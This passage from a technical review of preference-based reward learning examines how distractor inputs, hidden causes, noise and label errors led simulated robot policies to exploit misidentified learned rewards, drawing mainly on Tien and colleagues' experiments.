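A saliency map plots the gradient of the learned reward with respect to each input at each step of an attempt. If the gradient for angular velocity is positive, the reward model would give a slightly faster arm a slightly higher reward. The gradient applies only near the states where the researchers computed it. A small gradient can also matter if the input varies a lot, so Tien and colleagues also plotted each input's spread over the attempt.

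EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, compares two reward functions directly, without training a policy. Some differences between rewards cannot change which policy is best. Doubling every reward is one, and another is a bonus for entering a state that the agent has to pay back on leaving. EPIC converts both rewards to a standard form that removes such bonuses, then computes their correlation $\rho$ over a chosen set of states and actions:

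$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. A Feeding reward that received all the causal features had a distance of 0.165 from the true reward on states from the comparisons, a correlation of about 0.95. On states from policy training, Tien and colleagues report 0.309 in one analysis and 0.130 in another, apparently for the same reward. The same reward can therefore look good or mediocre depending on the states used to measure it.

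KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's behaviour has moved from the recorded attempts. Let $p$ be the distribution of state-action pairs in the recordings and $q$ their distribution under the new policy. Tien and colleagues took 50 attempts from each and trained another network, the discriminator, to tell which source a pair came from. Its raw output $\ell(s,a)$ estimates $\log\big(q(s,a)/p(s,a)\big)$, so the divergence in both directions together is

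$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\approx\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_p[\ell]$$

For two bell curves of equal width, this sum is the square of the distance between their centres, with the distance measured in standard deviations, so a value of 9 would mean a shift of three standard deviations. A good policy will also differ from recordings that consist mostly of partly random behaviour, so a large divergence is not bad in itself.

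### High accuracy and bad policies

The table gives the results for the largest set of comparisons. In the last three columns, the first number is for the policy trained on the learned reward and the second for the policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Distractors | Test accuracy | Learned reward | True reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 8 of 13 | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10.0% / 82.7% |
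| Feeding | 21 of 40 | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60.3% / 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 23 of 42 | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1.3% / 97.0% |
| Lunar Lander | 1 of 9 | 94.3% | −1.4 / −6.3 | −747.1 / 178.6 | not defined |

In every row, the learned reward is higher for the worse policy, so these are cases of reward misidentification. The gaps are also large. Itch Scratching has the second-smallest gap, after Lunar Lander, at 6.3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this means the reward model predicts a 99.8% probability that a judge would prefer the policy that almost never scratches the itch.

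In Reacher, the network misordered 4.6% of the pairs it had trained on. The true reward orders every pair correctly and depends only on inputs the network received, so the network had not learned it. This may help explain what went wrong, because distractors can improve the predictions of an imperfect fit even when the causes are measured exactly.

But distractors cannot explain every result in the table. In Lunar Lander, where a program steers a small craft down to a landing pad, the only distractor is the craft's angular velocity, and the policy still did terribly. The true reward depends on how much the craft's state has improved since the previous step, but the inputs that Tien and colleagues list do not include the previous state. The reward model may therefore have lacked information it needed.

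Three seeds are enough to establish a difference like 1.3% against 97.0%. They are weak evidence for smaller effects, because even if two conditions were equally good, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that all three runs of a given condition beat all three runs of the other. The averages also don't show how much the runs varied, so a success rate of 60.3% in Feeding could come from three mediocre policies, or from two good ones and a complete failure.

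In an earlier version of the paper, titled *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien and colleagues seem to have fitted each reward once in their tests of model size and repeated only the reinforcement learning with different seeds. If they did the same in the main test, the three runs cannot show how much the learned reward would change with fresh recordings. They have published the code and data for Reacher and Lunar Lander, so other researchers could check this.

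### Reacher: why the arm spins

Removing the distractors provides the best evidence that they cause some of these failures. In Reacher, performance improved when Tien and colleagues deleted the distractors from the reward model's inputs, and it declined almost linearly with the number they left in. Since the tasks, the true reward and the causal features stayed the same, the extra inputs must have caused the decline.

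The saliency map for the full reward model shows a slight positive gradient for one of the angular velocities. A policy can raise that velocity far beyond its recorded range by applying torque at every step. Even this small gradient then produces a large reward, as it did for the swinging elbow in the invented example, so the trained arm spins.

The scores fit this account. In the standard version of Reacher, an attempt lasts 50 steps and the fingertip is always within about 0.41 units of the target, so the distance penalty can total at most about 21 points. The policy trained on the learned reward lost 42.7 points, so at least half of its losses must have come from the torque penalty, as we would expect from an arm that keeps using torque to spin.

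Angular velocity may not be the only input that lowers performance. If it were, performance should drop when that input is present and stay level as others are added. A gradual decline suggests that several distractors contribute, unless the curve averages over different selections of inputs. The joint angles and target coordinates could contribute by giving the network a second, rougher way to estimate the distance that works on the recorded attempts but fails elsewhere.

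### Feeding: a wrong function of the right input

Removing the distractors did not help in Feeding. Tien and colleagues traced the main error to a causal feature, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

The true reward depends on the distance between the two, which is the same 10 cm in front of the mouth as 10 cm behind it. The reward model receives the relative position as three signed numbers and has to learn the distance from them. Take only the front-to-back component $d$, and let it be negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. Simplified to this one direction, the true and learned rewards are

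$$r_{\text{true}}=-|d|,\qquad r_{\text{learned}}=d$$

The true and learned rewards are identical while the spoon is in front of the mouth. Once it has gone 10 cm past, the true reward is −10 and the learned reward is +10. If the recorded attempts seldom go past the mouth, the two functions can't be told apart using either the training pairs or the held-out pairs. The saliency map showed a nearly constant positive gradient for this component, whereas a correct reward's gradient would change sign at the mouth. As a result, the robot moved its arm into the patient's head, past it and behind it. It would pass the mouth on the way, which may be why the policy still succeeded 60.3% of the time.

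The learned reward still relies on a correlate of the outcome, but the correlate is a function of a causal feature, so deleting inputs cannot correct it. Recordings in which the spoon overshoots could correct it, as could giving the reward model the distance as a single number.

In the earlier version of the paper, Tien and colleagues tested something close to the second remedy. They gave a linear reward model three hand-chosen inputs for Feeding: the distance to the mouth, the amount of food in the mouth and the amount on the floor. With only 2,000 comparisons, the resulting policy succeeded 99.7% of the time. The set-up also differed in other ways, such as using only pairs at least 60 places apart in the ranking, so the distance input may not explain all of the success.

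Itch Scratching may involve the same kind of mistake. Tien and colleagues found large positive gradients there for two components of the tool's position relative to the target and for two inputs they describe as the last two degrees of freedom of the robot's arm. Going by the order of their published list, those two inputs are movement commands rather than joint angles. Tien and colleagues label the commands as causal because the true reward penalizes large movements. But a reward that rises steadily with a command favours movement in one direction, whereas the true reward penalizes movement in both.

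Even so, removing distractors seems to have helped in Itch Scratching. The KL divergences moved in opposite directions in the two tasks:

| Task | With distractors | Without distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 4.732 | 6.985 |
| Itch Scratching | 18.749 | 8.570 |

In terms of the two bell curves, the shift grew from about 2.2 to 2.6 standard deviations in Feeding and shrank from about 4.3 to 2.9 in Itch Scratching. The Feeding result fits the explanation above, since a policy that chases the signed position will leave the recorded range with or without the distractors. The increase itself may be chance, because the values have no error bars.

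The improvement in Itch Scratching is hard to interpret. The value 8.570 also appears in a separate analysis, for a reward model with a hand-built input that indicates whether the robot has just made a proper scratch. The distractor test therefore probably included that input too, at least in the condition without distractors. If the discriminator also received fewer inputs in that condition, part of the fall would be automatic, because removing inputs can never make two distributions easier to tell apart.

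### Adding inputs to a reward that works

In the earlier version of the paper, Tien and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, starting with the few hand-chosen inputs and adding the simulator's ordinary measurements step by step. The hand-chosen inputs alone gave success rates of 99.7% in Feeding and 90.7% in Itch Scratching, but success fell as the number of inputs grew. The reward model was linear and still had all the original inputs, so it could have kept its old solution by giving the new inputs zero weight.

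In both tasks the fitted model instead put a large weight on force. Every successful feeding attempt involved contact with the patient's mouth, while in most failed attempts the robot dropped the food or waved its arm without touching anyone. Force therefore separates successful attempts from failed ones quite well. Policies trained on this reward pressed the spoon against the patient's head or torso, and in Itch Scratching the robot pushed the tool against its own base. De Haan and colleagues' driving network made a similar mistake with the brake light.

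The reward model started with different inputs in this experiment than in the later one, where removing distractors did nothing for Feeding, so the two results need not conflict. In the earlier experiment, the hand-chosen inputs included the correct distance, so the model had a good reward that extra inputs could make worse. In the later one, the signed position remained a problem with or without distractors. The two versions also classify the inputs differently. The earlier version uses force as its main example of a spurious feature, while the later one lists the spoon's force on the patient as causal, so Tien and colleagues would have kept it when they removed the distractors.

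Force affects the patient's comfort, but more force is not better, so it could reasonably be labeled a distractor or not. The measured effect of "removing distractors" depends on such choices in any experiment on hand-built features. Tien and colleagues also added the ordinary measurements in the simulator's default order, so we cannot tell from the curve whether an effect comes from having more inputs or from adding a particularly harmful one.

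To check whether the effect was limited to recordings made by a program, the researchers had a person steer the robot through attempts that deliberately ranged from good to bad. With ten of these recordings, the policy again did better when the reward model received the hand-chosen inputs and fewer of the ordinary measurements.

### Inputs that are pure noise

All the distractors so far are part of the robot's world and tend to change when its behaviour changes. A reward model may also receive inputs unrelated to the task, such as the room temperature when a robot is tidying toys, and these can also do harm, but in a different way.

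Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, added random numbers to the state in standard simulated tasks. At every step, they drew each number from a Gaussian distribution, independently of everything else. In Cheetah-run, where a two-legged robot must run fast, making 90% of the inputs noise expands the state from 17 inputs to 171. Their baseline was PEBBLE, an algorithm that collects comparisons and fits the reward while the policy is training. A program gave it 1,000 comparisons based on the true reward.

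They compared PEBBLE with their own method, R2N, which limits the connections from the inputs to the networks. R2N starts by deleting 80% of these connections at random. While the reward model trains, R2N repeatedly removes the weakest 20% of the remaining connections and adds the same number where the gradient is largest. The table gives the final true reward in Cheetah-run, averaged over five seeds.

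| Share of noise inputs | PEBBLE | R2N |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 765 | 710 |
| 50% | 678 | 737 |
| 70% | 474 | 598 |
| 90% | 238 | 385 |
| 95% | 109 | 280 |

Both PEBBLE's reward model and its policy receive the noise, so either could contribute to its collapse. Muslimani and colleagues tested the two separately at a 90% noise share. Applying their method only to the reward model raised the score from 238 to 265, a difference within the margin of error. Applying it only to the policy's networks raised the score to 327, and applying it to both raised it to 385. Most of the damage that the method can repair therefore seems to be in the policy, though cleaning up the reward model also helps once the method is applied to the policy.

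More comparisons did not solve the problem either. With 90% noise, increasing the number of comparisons from 100 to 10,000 raised PEBBLE's score only from 176 to 277. If errors in the reward were the main obstacle, the extra comparisons should have helped much more.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect less harm to the learned reward from pure noise. Suppose that the reward model gives small accidental weights $v_k$ to noise inputs $\xi_k$, so that the learned reward at each step is

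$$\hat r=r+\sum_k v_k\,\xi_k$$

The policy cannot influence $\xi_k$, which averages zero. Every policy therefore has the same expected learned reward with or without the noise terms, and the best policy stays the best. The noise does make the reward signal more erratic, which slows learning. In contrast, the robot can increase its learned reward by spinning its arm faster. In a neural network, noise can interact with the other inputs in more complicated ways, but the policy still cannot steer the noise to increase the reward.

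Accidental weight on noise is also easier to detect than weight on a correlated distractor, because the weight on noise worsens predictions on held-out pairs.

Muslimani and colleagues also tested noise that was harder to distinguish from real inputs. Each added input had the same distribution of values as some real input, but they drew it independently, so it still had no correlation with the reward. With 4,000 comparisons and noise making up 90% of the inputs, PEBBLE's score fell from 263 with ordinary noise to 94, and R2N's fell from 434 to 220.

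R2N therefore probably would not have fixed Reacher. It keeps and adds connections that help predict the labels, and a correlated distractor also helps predict them. Two later methods use outside information about which inputs matter. *Masked IRL* (2025), which learns rewards from demonstrations, uses a language model to identify the relevant state inputs from the instruction, then trains the reward model to ignore the others. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds a reason to each comparison.

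Label noise is a separate problem. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated judges whose mistakes depend on features of the behaviour. In most of their settings, an ordinary learning method did better than one designed to resist label noise.

### When a person gives the labels

Tien and colleagues labelled their comparisons with a program that could distinguish any two attempts, however small the difference in true reward, and whose labels didn't depend on how smooth or confident an attempt looked. People don't reliably notice small differences or ignore appearances, so experiments with synthetic labels can't show how large the error would be with human judges.

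Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, compared the two sources of labels on a simulated arm that has to open a drawer. One of the researchers judged 300 pairs of clips without knowing which clip in each pair had the higher true reward. He had no preference in 55 cases and agreed with the true reward in 97.6% of the rest. The reward model fitted to his labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.97, the highest of any they trained.

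They then used the learned reward for planning instead of training a policy by reinforcement learning. At each step, the planner generated 256 variations on what a competent policy would do, scored them with the learned reward, and acted on a weighted average of the best. On its own, the competent policy opened the drawer every time. When the planner optimized strongly for the learned reward, the arm failed in all 20 runs, typically pulling about 10 cm short of the handle.

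The judge's few errors did not explain the result. When a program ordered all 300 pairs by true reward, the planner opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did equally well after Bakshi and Bose removed 55 pairs at random. When they instead removed the 55 pairs that the judge couldn't separate and ordered the rest correctly, the planner never opened the drawer. Those close pairs evidently contained information that the planner needed, which a synthetic judge such as this program supplies automatically.

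This suggests that synthetic labels make reward learning look easier than it is, but the result did not hold on a second task, in which the arm slides a plate. Hard search scored 1,066 on that task with human labels and 499 with synthetic labels for the same pairs. The synthetic labels in that comparison contained deliberate errors, unlike those of Tien and colleagues. Bakshi and Bose did not isolate the effect of distractors, so the failures they saw may have different causes from the spinning arm's.

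They also replaced the list of state measurements with camera images, using 500 synthetic labels for the drawer. Held-out accuracy hardly changed (0.87 against 0.88), but hard search opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs. An image has no separate entry for angular velocity or force, so a researcher who suspects a distractor in an image cannot simply delete it.

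## Simulated robots: hiding a cause from the reward model

A reward model should get worse when it loses an input that the true reward depends on, though removing a distractor can improve it. Tien and colleagues tested this in the feeding task by taking the food out of the reward model's inputs. They still labelled the comparisons by the full true reward, including its terms for the food.

| Reward used to train the policy | Food observed? | True reward | Success |
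|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Yes | 126.1 | 97.3% |
| Learned | No | −120.8 | 4.0% |
| True | No | 128.9 | 99.0% |

The policy in the last row did not observe the food either, yet it almost always succeeded, so the available observations were enough for a good policy. A robot can feed someone without monitoring the food if it has learned to hold the spoon level and move it smoothly. Training on the true reward makes this possible because the reward drops when food falls, which gives the policy information that its inputs lack. The learned reward cannot provide this information because it gives a full spoon and an empty one the same score if all other inputs are equal.

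The figures in the last row are identical to those for the true-reward policy in the main experiment, so they probably come from the same runs. Tien and colleagues had added several inputs to the simulator's standard list so that the reward model could infer the true reward. They do not list exactly which inputs they removed for "partial observation", but if they went back to the standard list, they also hid other causes from the reward model, such as the robot's force on the patient.

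### Where the weight went

When the food was hidden from the reward model, the saliency maps showed more weight on one component of the mouth-to-spoon vector, one joint angle and two components of the action. The resulting policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food.

Tien and colleagues write that the joint angle and the two action components do not affect the true reward. This is correct for the joint angle, but the action components do affect it. A steady weight on them is still wrong, for the same reason as in Itch Scratching. The reward model that observed the food also put too much weight on the same component of the spoon's position, so hiding the food did not introduce this error.

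The two-input example predicts this shift of weight when a cause disappears. Tien and colleagues class the spoon's orientation as a distractor, but once the food counts are hidden, it becomes valuable evidence of them, since a tipped spoon spills. They don't mention any increase in its weight. Perhaps the network had trouble with it, as it did with the signed distance to the mouth, because the best tilt is a middle value and the reward should fall on both sides of it.

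### An error that shows before optimization

The diagnostics differ sharply between the two learned rewards:

| Measure | Food observed | Food hidden |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC distance to the true reward, states from the comparisons | 0.165 | 0.684 |
| EPIC distance to the true reward, states from policy training | 0.309 | 0.699 |
| KL divergence between the recordings and the new policy | 4.732 | 45.731 |

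An EPIC distance of 0.684 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.06 with the true reward, compared with 0.95 when the reward model observes the food. The model is therefore already wrong on the states used to fit it, before any policy optimizes its reward. After optimization, the KL divergence corresponds to a shift of about 6.8 standard deviations away from the recordings, compared with 2.2 when the reward model observed the food.

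EPIC could not have been used as an early warning in practice, because computing it requires the true reward. A researcher with only human comparisons would look at held-out accuracy, which Tien and colleagues don't report for the case with hidden food. They also don't report how the learned reward scored the bad policy against the good one, so we can't tell whether this case meets the definition of reward misidentification.

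The large EPIC distance doesn't settle whether the learned reward is accurate, because EPIC compares rewards step by step while judges compare whole attempts. Suppose each attempt lasts 100 steps. The true reward is zero except at one random step, where it equals the quality of the attempt, a number that averages zero across attempts. The learned reward spreads the same total evenly over all 100 steps. It ranks every pair of attempts correctly, but its step-by-step correlation with the true reward is only 0.1. If both rewards depend only on the current state, their EPIC distance is 0.67, almost the value in the table.

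### Missing information or misplaced weight

With full observation, the learned reward led to 97.3% success in this test but 60.3% in the main experiment. Tien and colleagues don't explain the difference. The size of the reward network might, since Feeding with the largest dataset was the only case in which larger networks steadily improved the policy, but they don't state which size they used here. Chance may also have contributed. Hiding the food clearly reduced success, but the drop could be 56 or 93 percentage points, depending on which result is the baseline.

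One task can show that hiding a cause from the reward model may ruin a policy, but not how often this happens. Feeding is a hard case because the robot can bring the spoon to the mouth, which the reward model sees, while failing to keep the food on it, which the reward model doesn't see. If the food could not fall off, hiding it would probably do little harm.

There are also two possible explanations for the 4.0%. The visible inputs may not contain enough information for a good reward, or they may contain enough but the fitting weighted them wrongly. One possible reward is 1 whenever the robot does what the policy with 99.0% success would do, and 0 otherwise. This reward needs only the visible inputs, and that policy maximizes it. So an adequate reward exists, provided the reward model receives everything the policy does. But fitting searches for the reward that best predicts the judge's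 choices, which may be a different one.

In a simulator, researchers could test this more directly by predicting the true reward at each step from the visible inputs as accurately as possible, then training a policy on the prediction. If this policy also spilled the food, better weights would not have been enough. If it succeeded, the problem would lie in fitting the reward model to comparisons. Researchers could also both hide the food and delete the joint angles, to see how much harm the substitutes do. Tien and colleagues report neither test.

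In the recordings, a spoon near the mouth may usually still hold food, so its position predicts reward well. The same position predicts reward much less well under a policy that rushes to the mouth. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the first test's prediction on the new policy's behaviour.

### When history can replace the hidden input

If the spoon tips over at step 30, it will be empty at step 80. The state at step 80 may not show this, but the earlier states do. The reward model of Tien and colleagues can't use those earlier states because it scores each step separately. According to *PrefMoE* (2026), early methods for learning from preferences usually scored each step separately too, but recent ones increasingly use transformers, which process a whole sequence, because people's judgments depend on what came before.

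Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, gave the reward model an explicit memory $h$, which it updates at every step:

$$h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t),\qquad r(\tau)=\sum_t R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1})$$

They learned both $\delta$ and $R$ with an LSTM, a neural network that carries a list of numbers from one step to the next. A program labelled each trajectory with its total true reward, which is more informative than a comparison.

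In one of the paper's five tasks, an agent collects reward in a treasure zone only if it has already picked up a key elsewhere. The state contains the agent's position but not whether it has the key. A reward model without memory had a mean squared error of 7.76 in predicting total reward, compared with 0.39 for the paper's preferred model with memory.

Policies in these tasks did poorly without the hidden information, even when trained on the true reward. An agent at a given spot should head for the treasure if it has the key and for the key if it doesn't. Early and colleagues therefore passed the reward model's memory to the policy along with the reward. In Feeding, by contrast, the policy didn't need to observe the food.

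Memory alone wasn't always enough. In a version of Lunar Lander, the craft had to spend 50 steps on the pad, then take off and hover. Only one of three designs with memory reliably produced hovering. It fed the current state and action directly into the final calculation, so the memory only had to store the past. Early and colleagues built their tasks so that the visible path determined the hidden information exactly, and it could be stored in at most two numbers.

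More recent evidence comes from a real robot. In *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate a robot's progress from camera images, with and without images from earlier in the attempt. In one task, the robot had to fit a block over four pegs four times in a row, so the scene looked similar after each insertion. Policies trained with the earlier images made 67 successful insertions out of 80, compared with 46 without them. When the model had also learned from edited images of failures, the numbers were 71 with the earlier images and 50 without.

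History raised the number of trials in which all four insertions were completed from 7 to 13 out of 20, and from 9 to 15 with the edited failures. Neither increase would be convincing alone with so few trials, but the two are consistent with each other. On three simulated tasks without such repetition, history raised average success by less, from 72.2% to 75.1% and from 80.6% to 86.8%. The study tests memory in a reward model but not preference learning, because the labels came from each image's position in a successful recording rather than from a judge's comparisons.

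### Having the history without using it

A reward model can receive the full history and still miss a relevant fact in it. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that score a robot's progress from 0 to 100, on 24 tasks where the current image is not enough to judge progress. Each model's average error was between 15.6 and 31.0, even for models that read the whole history. These errors fell by 77–82% when the researchers replaced the general instruction with a description of the current step that included the relevant fact from the past.

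A model that uses only the current image cannot avoid some error. Suppose a robot has to press a button eight times. The images after the first and seventh presses look the same, but the true progress is 12.5 and 87.5. The model must give both the same score, so its average error over the two images is at least half the gap, or 37.5. A model with memory can avoid this error only if it counts the presses correctly.

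The 77–82% fall in error overstates what the missing fact contributes, because the researchers also gave the models the true start and end of every step and the true progress at the start of each one. In a task with eight equal steps, this information alone narrows the answer to a range of 12.5 points. When the models had to start each step from their own previous estimate, the error fell by between 7% and 70%.

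*From Passive Observer to Active Critic* (2026) also found that history helps but isn't enough. Average error was 59.50 with only the current image and 36.61 with only the video. Combining the video with separate images of the first and current states gave better results, because video features lose spatial detail. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) proposes keeping a compact record of which subgoals the robot has completed, still has to do or has undone.

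Memory can't recover every hidden fact. If the patient cares about the temperature of the food and no sensor ever responds to it, even an unlimited history won't reveal it. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) says that memory can in principle resolve all forms of partial observability, which is too strong if it includes cases like this one.

Where the history does contain evidence, a learner can use it to calculate a belief, a probability for each possible hidden state. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse rewards based on such beliefs. The calculation needs a model of how the hidden state changes and what observations it produces, and errors in that model can accumulate. They bound the average error in the belief after $t$ steps by

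$$\frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}\,c,\qquad \alpha=(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi)$$

Here $c$ depends on how wrong the model is. $\kappa_P$, between 0 and 1, is the smallest overlap between the possible next states from two different hidden states. It is high when past states quickly stop affecting the current one. $\kappa_\Phi$ measures the same kind of overlap between observations, so it is high when observations reveal little about the hidden state. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the error stays below $c/(1-\alpha)$ however long the attempt lasts.

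Spilt food does not satisfy this condition. Food on the floor stays there, and food on the spoon usually stays on the spoon between steps, so $\kappa_P$ is close to 0. Then $\alpha$ is close to $4-3\kappa_\Phi$, which is above 1 unless the observations are almost uninformative. The guarantee therefore does not cover lasting facts, which a reward model most needs to remember. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that tracks the spoon's tilt might still work. Errors in the belief also pass into the learned reward, and collecting more comparisons does not remove them.

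### When the expert sees more than the learner

Imitation learning has a similar problem, because an expert may act on information that the learner lacks. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give the example of learning to drive from drone footage. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds, $Z$, but not the tail light of the car in front, $L$, which the driver uses to choose an action $X$. In their simplest version, every quantity is 0 or 1, $U$ is a coin flip independent of $Z$, and $\oplus$ gives 1 when its two inputs differ:

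$$L=Z\oplus U,\qquad X=Z\oplus(1-L),\qquad Y=X\oplus Z\oplus L$$

The driver's reward $Y$ is always 1. Any policy that uses only $Z$ gets 0.5 on average, including one that copies how often drivers take each action given $Z$. Unlike in Feeding, no policy based on the available observations does well.

They prove that copying works if the learner observes everything that influenced the expert's action. It can also work with less, as long as some set of visible inputs accounts for every link between the expert's action and the reward, apart from the action's own effect. If the tail light influenced the driver but had no separate effect on the reward, the footage would be enough. When only the causal diagram is known, this condition is necessary and sufficient. If it fails, the recorded data may still help. For example, if all of the action's influence on the reward passes through a visible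 variable, the learner can try to reproduce the expert's results on that variable. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) instead uses earlier parts of the trajectory to separate the expert's reasons from hidden noise.

Adding inputs can also break the condition. In a modified highway example, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim let the learner see when a car on the left brakes. The tail light and the weather both affect that braking, and the weather also affects the reward. Using the braking as an input creates a misleading link between the driver's action and the weather. The gap between the learner's and the expert's reward distributions was 0.0018 without this input and 0.2937 with it.

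In Feeding, the policy with 99.0% success apparently used only visible inputs, so a learner with the same inputs could copy it without observing the food. A reward model with those inputs failed because it had to predict the judge's labels, which depended on the food.

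## Simulated robots: what makes the error larger or smaller

Besides changing the reward model's inputs, Tien and colleagues varied the amount of data, label accuracy, network size and task complexity. They also tried two remedies, but neither worked.

### More comparisons

The datasets came in three sizes, made by recording 40, 120 or 324 attempts and comparing every pair, which gives 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. In Feeding, the policy's success rate rose from 5.7% with the smallest dataset to 43.7% with the middle one and 60.3% with the largest. But in Reacher, the policy's true reward was lowest with the largest dataset.

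The largest dataset has 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest but only eight times as many attempts. All the attempts come from the same source, a good policy with six levels of random actions mixed in, so a larger dataset covers the same range of behaviour more densely. More data of this kind reduces the estimation part of the error but not the part due to distribution shift. In Feeding, the estimation part was evidently large with 40 attempts. With 324, the reward model had still learned the wrong function of the spoon's position, which more attempts of the same kind would not correct.

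This explains why extra data might fail to help in Reacher, but not why it would do harm. To save computation, Tien and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the penalty on large weights using only the middle-sized dataset, and those settings may have suited the largest dataset less well. The harm could also be due to chance, since there were three runs per condition. The way they made the recordings probably matters less, because the results were no better when they recorded Reacher attempts at successive stages of a policy's training instead of mixing in random actions.

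In HalfCheetah, the true reward depends mainly on forward speed, which is one of the reward model's inputs. Tien and colleagues found clear reward misidentification there only with little data. The reward model has to find one input and learn that higher values are better, so a modest number of comparisons may be enough. They also got a poor policy with the largest dataset, but they attributed it to the reinforcement learning.

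### Wrong labels

The judge in these experiments never made a mistake. To study judges who do, Tien and colleagues adapted four kinds of simulated error from *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences. Two of them change the probability that the judge prefers clip $B$ to clip $A$, where each clip has $H$ steps:

$$P(B\succ A)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\left(r_t^B-r_t^A\right)\right)$$

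A *stochastic* judge has a finite $\beta$ and so sometimes prefers the worse clip, mostly when the two are close. A *myopic* judge has $\gamma$ below 1 and gives more weight to the end of the clip. With $\gamma=0.9$, the step 20 places before the last counts 12% as much as the last one. A *skipping* judge gives no answer when both clips have a total reward below some threshold, so the reward model never learns which of two bad attempts is worse. A judge who makes *mistakes* gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability $\epsilon$, however obvious the right one is. *RIME* (2024), on a method for learning from noisy labels, also lists a judge who answers "equal" when the difference in reward is small.

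The table shows how far the policy moved from the recordings, measured by KL divergence, with correct labels and with labels from a stochastic judge.

| Task | Correct labels | Stochastic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding, with distractors | 4.732 | 13.188 |
| Feeding, without distractors | 6.985 | 8.046 |
| Reacher, 7,140 comparisons | 6.762 | 8.856 |
| Reacher, 52,326 comparisons | 7.365 | 6.739 |

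In Feeding, wrong labels did much more harm when the reward model also received distractors. They increased the shift between the two bell curves from 2.2 to 3.6 standard deviations with distractors, and from 2.6 to 2.8 without them. Tien and colleagues also report that the policy performed much worse when the two problems occurred together.

The stochastic judge's errors match those the Bradley-Terry loss assumes, so the main harm should come from sampling error, which correlated distractors amplify. We would therefore expect the interaction in Feeding, based on the two-input example.

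In Reacher, the policy got worse when Tien and colleagues increased the number of noisy comparisons, although more comparisons should reduce sampling error. They suggest that the added attempts resemble the existing ones, so a larger share of the pairs are close and easy to mislabel. This explanation is unconvincing because two attempts drawn at random from 324 are no more alike on average than two drawn from 120. If each level of randomness supplied the same number of attempts, the share of pairs from the same level would rise only from 16.0% to 16.4%. The policy also did worst with the most data even when every label was correct, so the decline may have little to do with the noise.

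Neither accuracy nor divergence indicated the decline. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than a model trained on less data, which had 98.5% accuracy. In Reacher with noisy labels, the divergence fell from 8.856 to 6.739 as the dataset grew, even though the policy got worse.

Tien and colleagues see a sign of causal confusion in the EPIC distances between the Feeding rewards and the true reward:

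| States used for the measurement | Correct labels | Stochastic judge |
|---|---|---|
| From the recordings | 0.165 | 0.136 |
| From policy training | 0.130 | 0.164 |

The reward fitted to noisy labels looks slightly better on the recordings and slightly worse on the policy's states. The distances correspond to correlations with the true reward of 0.96 for this reward and 0.95 for the other on the recordings, and 0.95 and 0.97 on the policy's states. These are averages over three seeds without error bars, so the reversal could be chance. Even if it is real, a correlation of 0.95 on the policy's states doesn't explain a large loss in performance.

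### Mistakes that depend on the behaviour

A judge's mistakes can also depend on a distractor, and then they can give it weight even with unlimited data. Suppose that the judge finds it hard to tell two feeding attempts apart when the robot's elbow moves in much the same way in both. Let $\Delta c$ and $\Delta z$ be the differences in food and elbow bend, each with variance 1 and with correlation $\rho$. Let $m(\Delta z)$ be the judge's reliability, which is 1 when the judge follows the true reward and 0 when the judge guesses. If the differences in reward are small and the inputs are Gaussian, the fitted weights, as multiples of the true weight on food, are approximately

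$$\theta_c=\mathbb{E}[m],\qquad \theta_z=\rho\left(\mathbb{E}[m\,\Delta z^2]-\mathbb{E}[m]\right)$$

If the judge is equally reliable on every pair, the weight on elbow bend is zero. If the judge guesses on the half of the pairs with the most similar elbow bends, then at a correlation of 0.8 the weights are 0.50 on food and 0.34 on elbow bend. The reward model gives weight to elbow bend even though it has a perfect food sensor and there are no hidden causes, because the labels are informative only when the elbow bends differ clearly, and in those pairs elbow bend predicts food well. If the judge instead guesses on the half with the most different elbow bends, the weight on elbow bend is −0.34.

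Li and colleagues tested several judges whose mistakes depend on the behaviour, using the method from *RIME*. The method keeps a label if the reward model's current prediction roughly agrees with it, and otherwise discards or reverses it. In HalfCheetah, it used 1,000 comparisons collected during policy training. The table gives the final true reward, averaged over five runs, for different shares of wrong labels.

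| Where the mistakes fall | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On any pair, at random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| On pairs with similar states and actions | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| On pairs with different amounts of torque | 642 | 594 | 440 | 114 |
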